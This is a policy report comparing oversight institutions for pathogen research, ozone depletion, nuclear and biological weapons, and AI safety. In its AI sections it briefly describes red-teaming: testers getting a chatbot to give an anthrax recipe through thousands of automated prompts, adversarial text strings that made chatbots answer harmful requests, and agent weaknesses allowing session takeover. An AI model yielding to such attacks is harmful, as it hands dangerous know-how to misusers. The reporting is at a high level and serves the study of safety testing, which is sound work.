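The board had one more success when a 2024 government policy adopted much of its 2023 advice to widen the rules for research on dangerous pathogens. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes an organism more harmful. The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

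The order allowed 120 days for the replacement, which came out more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for seven kinds of research if the results could seriously harm society. The seven kinds include making an organism spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal falls within the ban. A single review body of officials and experts examines borderline projects and advises the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists report no such risk. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants for up to five years.

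Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the review body and the guidance are in place.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such work, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to an article on Huxiu. His concern is fair, because how strict the policy is depends almost entirely on what counts as a serious harm to society, and scientists have to judge this before they apply. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of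 foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will hold back work on infectious disease.

The old gap in coverage remains. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and its drafters acknowledge that reaching everyone would take a new law. A new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA also stops at federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

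NIH is replacing the RAC's guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes covering natural pathogens and toxins as well as altered organisms, strengthening local committees, and reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The rules would still bind only institutions with NIH funding. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

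### Expertise, independence and influence

The RAC could always find good molecular biologists, because universities trained them and members' terms were short enough to bring in new ones. A committee of this kind relies on expertise developed elsewhere, so it works well only in subjects that many people study. Few people studied gloves, alarms and human error, and no committee could have supplied the missing research. A committee can also lose its expertise quickly if its host stops appointing members, as the NSABB shows.

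The main weakness of expert advisory committees is their lack of independence. The RAC stood up to eminent scientists in 1982, but there is little evidence in its record that it could prevail in a disagreement with NIH. In December 1992 Bernadine Healy, then NIH director, allowed a dying patient to receive gene therapy without the committee's review. Members complained, but the decision stood. When Varmus tried to abolish the committee, it needed outside protest to survive.

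The RAC influenced the rules for a whole field and reviewed particular experiments from 1976 to 1997, just long enough to meet the twenty-year standard. It had this influence because NIH tied the committee's advice to funding that laboratories depended on. The NSABB had no comparable leverage, and the government dropped the policy based on its best work one day before it was due to take effect. The RAC's guidelines have remained in effect for seven years since the committee ended. NIH prepared their replacement through six regional listening sessions and an online comment form, without a standing committee of outside experts.

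## Treaty bodies: the Montreal Protocol and its nuclear and biological counterparts

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years and to convene panels of experts beforehand. Every UN member state belongs to the treaty, so no single government can end the reviews by letting a charter lapse. NIH, by contrast, can rewrite its biosafety guidelines without a standing committee of outside experts, and other governments have no say.

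The reviews mattered because the 1987 agreement was too weak to reverse the build-up of chlorine in the stratosphere. Halving the use of CFCs would only have slowed it. Governments had to tighten the controls several times, and they relied on the treaty's own bodies to assess how much tighter the controls could be.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

| Part | Who does the work | Who pays | When governments hear from it |
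|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Assessment Panel | Hundreds of atmospheric scientists | Mostly their employers | At least every four years |
| Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | Specialists in health, crops, ecosystems and materials | Mostly their employers | At least every four years |
| Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and its committees | Engineers, chemists and economists, many from industry | Mostly their employers | Every year |
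| Multilateral Fund | Its own staff, under a committee of 14 governments | Richer countries | At regular committee meetings, with new funding every three years |
| Ozone Secretariat | A small UN staff in Nairobi | All members | At every meeting of the members |

The treaty employs few of these experts, but it gives their employers a reason to keep them working on ozone. For the 2026 scientific assessment, authors had to finish their second drafts by the end of January, outside reviewers read them in April, and a panel met in Geneva in July to settle the summary for governments. NOAA's timetable lists these dates and has the full report going to the secretariat on 31 December. A university chemist can therefore start a study knowing roughly when governments will want the result.

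TEAP instead assesses whether users of a banned chemical could manage without it. In the late 1980s, electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, and their engineers knew better than diplomats what else might work. Once they reported that a substitute worked, other companies found it hard to claim that none existed. An expert employed by a manufacturer may favour its product or ask for a needless exemption. Mixed committees reduce this risk because a competitor's engineer can challenge a false claim, but they don't help when the whole industry wants the same thing.

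The Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed to create in 1990, pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitute chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. It also pays for ozone offices inside their governments, so even a country with no ozone research programme has officials who license imports and report figures. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved $174.5 million for 91 countries' first-stage plans to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate.

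Changes to most treaties bind a country only after it ratifies them. Under the Montreal Protocol, however, governments can tighten the limits on a chemical already on its lists through a quicker "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and richer countries. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every country in the treaty, including those that voted against it. In 1990 governments used an adjustment to turn the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

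Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment. Governments added HFCs through the Kigali Amendment of October 2016. Ten years later, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) and a later allAfrica report. Without adjustments, each tightening of the CFC limits could have taken as long.

### The hidden CFC-11 factories

The best test of these arrangements began in 2018, when someone was making large quantities of CFC-11 that no government had reported. Manufacturers had mainly used the chemical to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol banned production worldwide from 2010.

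Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions without knowing where they come from. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys the gas at a roughly known rate, so a year's emissions equal the amount destroyed minus the fall in the total amount in the atmosphere. If sunlight destroys 95,000 tonnes in a year but the total falls by only 28,000, then 67,000 tonnes must have been emitted. Some emissions are normal because old foam leaks for decades, but they should decline slowly.

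Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that the concentration of CFC-11, which had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, had since fallen only about half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent. A change in the circulation of the stratosphere might explain up to half of the apparent increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

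That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. This was good evidence of illegal use, but it could not show how much gas was escaping.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues provided that estimate in May 2019. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record a spike whenever the wind brings polluted air. They traced the winds backwards in computer models to work out where the gas had probably come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest with confidence, because much of the world's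 industry was too far from any station.

Governments had meanwhile asked the treaty's panels to investigate. TEAP concluded that leaks from old foam did not fully explain the emissions and that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 for foam. China inspected foam companies and closed illegal production sites, but reported seizing only about 30 tonnes of the gas. The other members never formally ruled that China had broken the treaty.

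Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 showed that emissions had fallen. One used measurements from remote sites around the world, and the other used the Korean and Japanese stations.

| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | During the increase | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About the same as in 2019 | About 70,000 in 2018 | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 | About 15,000 in 2014–2017 | 5,000 |

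The publicity and the inspections that followed probably completed a decline in illegal CFC-11 production that had already begun, for reasons nobody has established. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Much of the illegal gas is still inside foam in buildings and will leak out over the coming decades.

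The treaty's reporting system missed the violation because it relied on figures from governments. American taxpayers paid for NOAA's samples, and national research programmes, including those of South Korea, Japan and the United States, paid for most of the regional work. The members of the Montreal Protocol had no fund for monitoring stations and no power to make anyone keep them open. It was luck that two research stations were downwind of Shandong.

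### The Montreal Protocol in 2026

The treaty's members met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November and agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is unspent money from earlier. The total for 2024–2026 was $965 million, of which $525.6 million was new (InforMEA's *Decision XXXV/1*). The total has therefore fallen by 28 per cent and new contributions by almost a third.

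Governments had asked TEAP, their own expert panel, what the work would cost. It estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The secretariat calls the settlement "adequate", and the large unspent balance does suggest that countries have been slower to use the money than expected. But the settlement covers only about 57 per cent of TEAP's lower figure.

The Fund depends on a few contributors. In the previous round, five countries were due to pay 61 per cent of new contributions: the United States (22 per cent), Japan, Germany, Britain and France. The secretariat costs much less than the Fund. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments approved $5.9 million for the treaty's trust fund in 2026. That is less than Carnegie and its partners gave to nuclear groups in one round of grants that January.

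The most worrying result of the Kigali meeting was that governments put off a decision on new monitoring stations. In 2025 they had asked TEAP to include pilot monitoring projects in one of its funding scenarios, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In Kigali they discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but failed to agree on arrangements for host countries, liability or data sharing. A government might reasonably hesitate to host an instrument that could expose its own companies or a neighbour's. Still, eight years after the discovery of the CFC-11 emissions, scientists would have the same difficulty tracing emissions to a factory in many parts of the world.

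The existing ground network is also shrinking, as the WMO warned in September. Closing a station ends its readings and makes its long record less useful.

Governments also cut back the panels' work. TEAP's committees on foams and on methyl bromide, a pesticide, will normally report only every two years, and some technical groups will meet in person less often. Much of this is sensible, because the members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances and there are fewer exemptions to review. But governments would look to the foams committee for experts if there were another case like CFC-11.

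There is a similar puzzle over HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making another refrigerant. Measurements in the air show much higher emissions than countries report, and by late 2025 the panels had identified no new sources since 2015. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) called the wider question of unexplained HFC emissions one of the more contentious on that year's agenda. In Kigali, governments asked for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

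The treaty also deliberately exempts ozone-depleting chemicals made as raw materials, or "feedstocks", for other products, because its drafters expected little to escape and production to decline. Instead, use of these feedstocks grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that about 3.6 per cent of production leaks, compared with the 0.5 per cent assumed in earlier projections. If this continues, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so governments would probably need an amendment to remove it, which can take years, as the Kigali Amendment did.

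The assessment is on schedule, and NOAA has already posted the executive summary. The assessment also covers proposals to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which could damage ozone, so the panel's work now extends beyond the chemicals the protocol first controlled in 1987.

### Nuclear inspectors and test monitors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has its own inspectors, which the ozone treaty lacks. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. These countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits, and laboratories can detect traces of enriched uranium on cloth wiped across a surface.

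This system, known as safeguards, failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors learned of it after the 1991 Gulf War, although part of it was on a site they had been visiting regularly. They had checked the material Iraq declared and had little authority to look elsewhere. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each country can choose whether to sign it.

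In March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States, the agency's largest funder, had claimed the opposite and was about to invade Iraq. ElBaradei was right. The American government later opposed his reappointment, but gave up when too few other countries supported it. Few bodies in these fields have survived contradicting their main funder on such an important question.

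International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors still cannot enter a country that refuses them. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. After the June 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer confirm where the country's most highly enriched uranium was.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has not entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Governments nevertheless set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has built about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

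Like the seismograph stations of the 1960s, the network has other uses, including tsunami warnings, which probably help to keep it going. Unlike the ozone treaty's members, the governments that signed the test ban pay for their monitoring through a common budget. But they cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. The United States has accused China of carrying out a prohibited test, and the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) points out that inspections could help to settle such a dispute.

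### New START had inspections but no organisation

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They also exchanged data twice a year and sent each other thousands of notices when they moved or changed weapons. American and Russian officials did all this work, since the treaty had no secretariat or inspectors of its own. The two governments met in a treaty commission to discuss problems.

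One government could therefore easily stop taking part. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described reports of an informal deal to respect New START's limits for six months. The deal had no inspections or agreed definitions, so each government could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. The Arms Control Association said there was not even a "mutual understanding" on limits. Any such deal would have expired in August.

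A permanent secretariat could have kept trained staff and records together for the next agreement, although it would not have made Vladimir Putin let American inspectors in. That continuity matters more now that the United States has lost so many of its own negotiators.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons outright but has no body to verify compliance. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors, starting in 1989.

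From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The first objection is partly right, because a brewery and a weapons plant can use similar equipment, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. But inspections could have made a programme as big as the Soviet Union's much harder to hide.

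In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a support unit in Geneva with three staff, and it has about four today. The unit organises meetings and collects the yearly declarations that members have promised to make about their laboratories, though many members do not submit them. It has no authority to verify the declarations. By comparison, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff, and its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

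No treaty body oversees laboratory safety in general, but World Health Organization teams inspect the two laboratories that hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. These inspections show that governments will accept foreign safety inspectors in a dangerous laboratory, although the example covers only two laboratories.

### Which international organisations last

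These cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens to international organisations. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006, with data up to 2016. Each had at least three member states, a charter and some permanent administration. About 39 per cent of them (216) no longer existed by 2016. Lewis found that 59 per cent of American agencies had ended within a much shorter period. Intergovernmental bodies therefore seem to last longer, although the two studies define an ending differently.

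Wars, economic crises and shifts of power between countries were the leading immediate causes of organisations ending. Organisations with many members and a strong central structure were more likely to survive them. The risk of ending was high in an organisation's first three decades, then fell and levelled off at about fifty years.

Security organisations were also more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards for post or measurement. In the decade around the First World War, 46 per cent of non-technical organisations ended, compared with 11 per cent of technical ones, probably because governments still need services such as post when relations break down. Technical bodies had their worst decade during the Great Depression, when 29 per cent of them ended. The members of the Montreal Protocol are therefore right to worry about a shrinking budget, even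 though hardly anyone opposes the treaty's purpose.

Size may not fully explain survival, because a useful organisation attracts members and its usefulness may be what keeps it alive. The data exclude treaties between two countries, such as New START, and probably the Ozone Secretariat, which belongs to the UN Environment Programme. The cases still fit the findings well. New START, for example, had two members, no central staff and a subject on which the members were rivals.

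| | In operation since | Membership | How it checks on governments | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 198 parties | National reports, which outside scientists can compare with the air | Active, with less money |
| IAEA | 1957 | Nearly all countries | Inspections | Active, but some countries restrict access |
| Test-ban commission | 1997 | 187 signatories | Its own monitoring stations | Active, though the treaty is not in force |
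| New START | 2011 | 2 | Inspections until 2020 | Expired |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nearly 190 | Voluntary consultation and unchecked declarations | Meets regularly, with about four staff |

### Can a treaty body survive by doing nothing?

These survival figures may mean little, because governments often find it easier to ignore an organisation than to close it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni usually counts an organisation as dead only after it has been in disuse for ten years or more, so some of the survivors may have been doing very little. In a 2018 study of economic organisations, the political scientist Julia Gray judged about 38 per cent to be "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals.

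The objection applies strongly to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has lasted 51 years, but one of its main sponsors violated it on an enormous scale for at least the first 17, and it still has no way to detect another government doing the same. It may have helped make germ weapons shameful, which would be valuable, but that would be an achievement of the ban and little evidence that the four staff in Geneva have been effective. New START also remained formally in force for three years after Russia suspended its participation.

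The "zombie" label fits the Montreal Protocol poorly, because its parties added a new group of gases, HFCs, 29 years after its founding and made 22 decisions at their latest meeting. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The test-ban commission is almost the opposite of a zombie, because it has run a working network for decades under a treaty that has not yet entered into force.

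### Expertise, independence and influence

The Montreal Protocol's panels have kept their expertise for more than 35 years, well beyond the careers of many of their founders, by borrowing staff from universities, companies and government agencies. The IAEA hires its own inspectors, but it also depends on its member states for help. Since 1980, new inspectors have trained in measuring nuclear material at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention is too small to have much technical expertise.

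The IAEA has the stronger record of independence because it disagreed publicly with the United States over Iraq and suffered for it. The ozone panels have also given governments unwelcome news, including that official figures for CFC-11 could not be right and that the Fund needed far more money than it got. Governments accepted the CFC-11 finding but declined to pay what TEAP had recommended. The panels survived both disagreements, but sponsors who decide how often experts report can use that power to weaken them without objecting to any report.

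The ozone bodies have had more influence than any other institution considered so far. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit the treaty with protecting the climate as well as the ozone layer, since many of the banned chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases. They cite estimates that it will have prevented between 0.5 and 1 °C of warming by mid-century. But several of these writers helped to run the treaty's institutions, and the estimates assume that use of the chemicals would otherwise have grown by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year, an assumption they themselves call extreme. It is harder to dispute that governments asked the panels what was feasible, then repeatedly wrote stricter limits into binding law.

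CFCs were also an easier problem than nuclear or biological weapons. A few companies made most of them, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and no government thought it needed CFCs to survive. The IAEA has had less control over events. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. Inspections helped limit the spread, but so did alliances, threats and the choices of countries that never wanted a bomb. New START changed what its members deployed, but it lasted fifteen years, short of the twenty-year standard.

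## Which forms AI risk work takes today

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become, so AI has no equivalent of the Ozone Secretariat or the nuclear inspectors in Vienna. But it has examples of most of the other institutional forms, and the majority of them began in 2023 or later. Safety teams inside AI companies and evaluators that depend on those companies for access have only weak counterparts in the nuclear, ozone and biosafety cases.

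| Institution | Closest form | Began | Legal basis | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Civil-service body | 2023 | Ministers' decision | British government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Civil-service body | 2023 | Executive decision | US government |
| EU AI Office | Civil-service body | 2024 | Commission decision, with powers under the EU's AI Act | European Commission |
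| International AI Safety Report | Expert advisory committee | 2023 | Agreement at a summit | Mainly the British government |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Expert advisory committee | 2025 | General Assembly resolution | United Nations |
| Academic AI safety | Epistemic community and young discipline | 2000s | None | Universities, philanthropists, companies |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Professional society | 1979 | Non-profit | Dues and conferences |
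| PauseAI | Social movement | 2023 | Non-profit | Supporters and donors |
| Center for AI Safety | Scientists' association, in part | 2022 | Non-profit | Donors |
| Company safety teams | None | Varies | Employment contracts | The company |
| METR | None | 2023 | Non-profit | Donors |

### The British testing institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that November he announced an institute to test their products. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes how four experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax and, when it refused, sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. After such a test, the institute tells the company what worked. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they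 have tested.

The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October the government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". Because these stints are temporary, the institute will have to keep recruiting. Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute, stepped back from full-time work as its chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

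In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security and leave out bias and free speech. But he also told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute still works on the risk of losing control of AI, studying whether AI systems behave as their developers intend and how to control those that do not.

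No Act of Parliament created the institute, and ministers can move or close it without one. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent department, which Sunak had created three years earlier. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, near the centre of government. The institute survived the reorganisation and may have gained from it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found that other AI responsibilities had gone to two different departments. One consultant who works with the government had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

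A bigger weakness is that the institute has no legal right to see the models it tests. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by members of Parliament, lists this among ten gaps in British AI policy. In September the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

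It is unclear how much the companies show the institute even in normal times. The institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star says the institute's researchers are not told how companies train their best models. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company could explain its safety tests without explaining its training.

The institute's clearest influence is on the companies' safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that reports from the British testers had led it to fix weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Australia opened a similar centre in 2026, the year after Leung visited its government leaders, though it may have had other reasons.

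### American and European counterparts

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted it to help companies develop voluntary standards, test models for national security risks and assess foreign AI systems.

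Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about a ninth of the British institute's yearly budget. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would probably make the center harder to close, as Lewis found for American agencies in general, but the bill has only passed committee. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and replace "Standards" in the center's name with "Security". Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the money "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount.

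CAISI's testing has made at least one product safer. In 2025 its testers found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the session. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one working day. A company has strong reasons of its own to fix a flaw like this, so the case does not show what would happen if CAISI asked for an expensive change.

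The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of their use. The office's earlier work with outside experts produced a code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025, although Meta refused.

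### Two international panels

The summit where Sunak announced the British institute also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how to reduce the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development name representatives to an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers, who are mostly academics, decide what the report says. The British institute provides the secretariat, and its *Fourth progress report* lists the interim edition of May 2024 among its achievements. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with about 100 experts contributing to each.

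The report reviews existing research and does not recommend policies. Its influence is clearest in Kyle's letter of February 2025, which cites the report's warning about the danger from the models themselves to explain why the institute should keep studying it. The report may have helped protect this work when the institute was renamed, but Kyle might have kept it anyway.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must produce a summary report every year for a meeting of governments, and its work must be relevant to policy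 without prescribing any. The UN planned the first two of these meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Nobody can yet trace a government's decision to the panel's work.

Both panels use methods similar to those of the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel. However, the ozone scientists report to governments that can adjust an existing treaty, while the AI experts have no such treaty to inform.

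### The research community

Many of the people who now write these reports belong to a network that formed outside government. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call it an "AI safety epistemic community" in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They trace its ideas to research on human extinction and to two related movements. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and longtermism gives great weight to the interests of future generations. They found that the network recruits members and produces knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical research and prize competitions. They also found that its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing voice in debates about AI.

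This looks much like Haas's account of experts taking up influential posts. It is less certain that the community meets his full definition, because its members do not share one policy aim. Some want companies to stop building more powerful AI, while others work at those companies and hope to make it safe. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge reinforce each other. Haas's test, whether members would withdraw if evidence undermined their beliefs, is as hard to apply here as in the other fields.

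Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, but Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and related work. There is no reliable figure for the share who work at companies, though AI as a whole has moved heavily towards industry. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies hired 21 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. Safety researchers have an additional reason to join companies, because companies have the most powerful models and the computers needed to study them.

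University researchers can still do useful work on models they did not build. In 2023 a group that included Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University showed how to generate seemingly meaningless strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. The researchers warned the developers, who blocked those strings but could not rule out new ones. The next year Kolter joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. In June 2026 the same House committee that supported CAISI voted 29–0 to make permanent a pilot programme that gives academics computing power, according to Roll Call.

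### Who funds AI safety research

The largest philanthropic funder of AI risk work is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical AI safety research in one call for proposals, about five times what Carnegie and its partners gave to nuclear groups in their January 2026 round. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so some of the funding for AI risk research comes from someone with a financial interest in a leading AI developer.

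Governments are becoming a second source of funding. The British institute has more than £15 million for outside research grants. AI companies also contribute, often in kind. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to detect biological threats, will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. Credits cost the companies little and make a laboratory more dependent on their products.

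### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival, including AI. It belonged to the university's philosophy faculty but relied mainly on outside grants. In 2018 Open Philanthropy committed about £13 million to it.

The institute said that in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and that in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years, and blamed growing administrative friction with the faculty. Because it had been barred from fundraising, its closure cannot be attributed to a shortage of willing donors.

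The institute's AI policy group had already become a separate organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name it among the organisations now helping to make Britain strong in AI testing.

### Societies, protest and the statement on Anthropic

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scientific society for AI, held an early meeting on long-term AI risks at Asilomar in 2009. It chose the location because of the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering held there. Most participants doubted that AI would suddenly start improving itself beyond human control, but they wanted more research on keeping complex systems safe. The society still runs major conferences, but it is hard to trace any company or government decision about AI risk to it.

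No professional society yet does for AI safety what ABSA does for laboratories. The closest may be the International Association of Privacy Professionals, founded in 2000, which began offering a certification exam in AI governance in 2024. The exam covers law and management more than technical testing of models.

Protest over AI risk remains small. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to demand an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. Its local groups depend largely on volunteers. Its best-documented success so far is getting politicians to take a public position. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter, released by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to be open about the safety of a new model. The letter did not force the company to change anything.

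The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks helped found in San Francisco in 2022, combines research with campaigning. Its sister organisation co-sponsored a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. The Center is better known for its public statements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the first, a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

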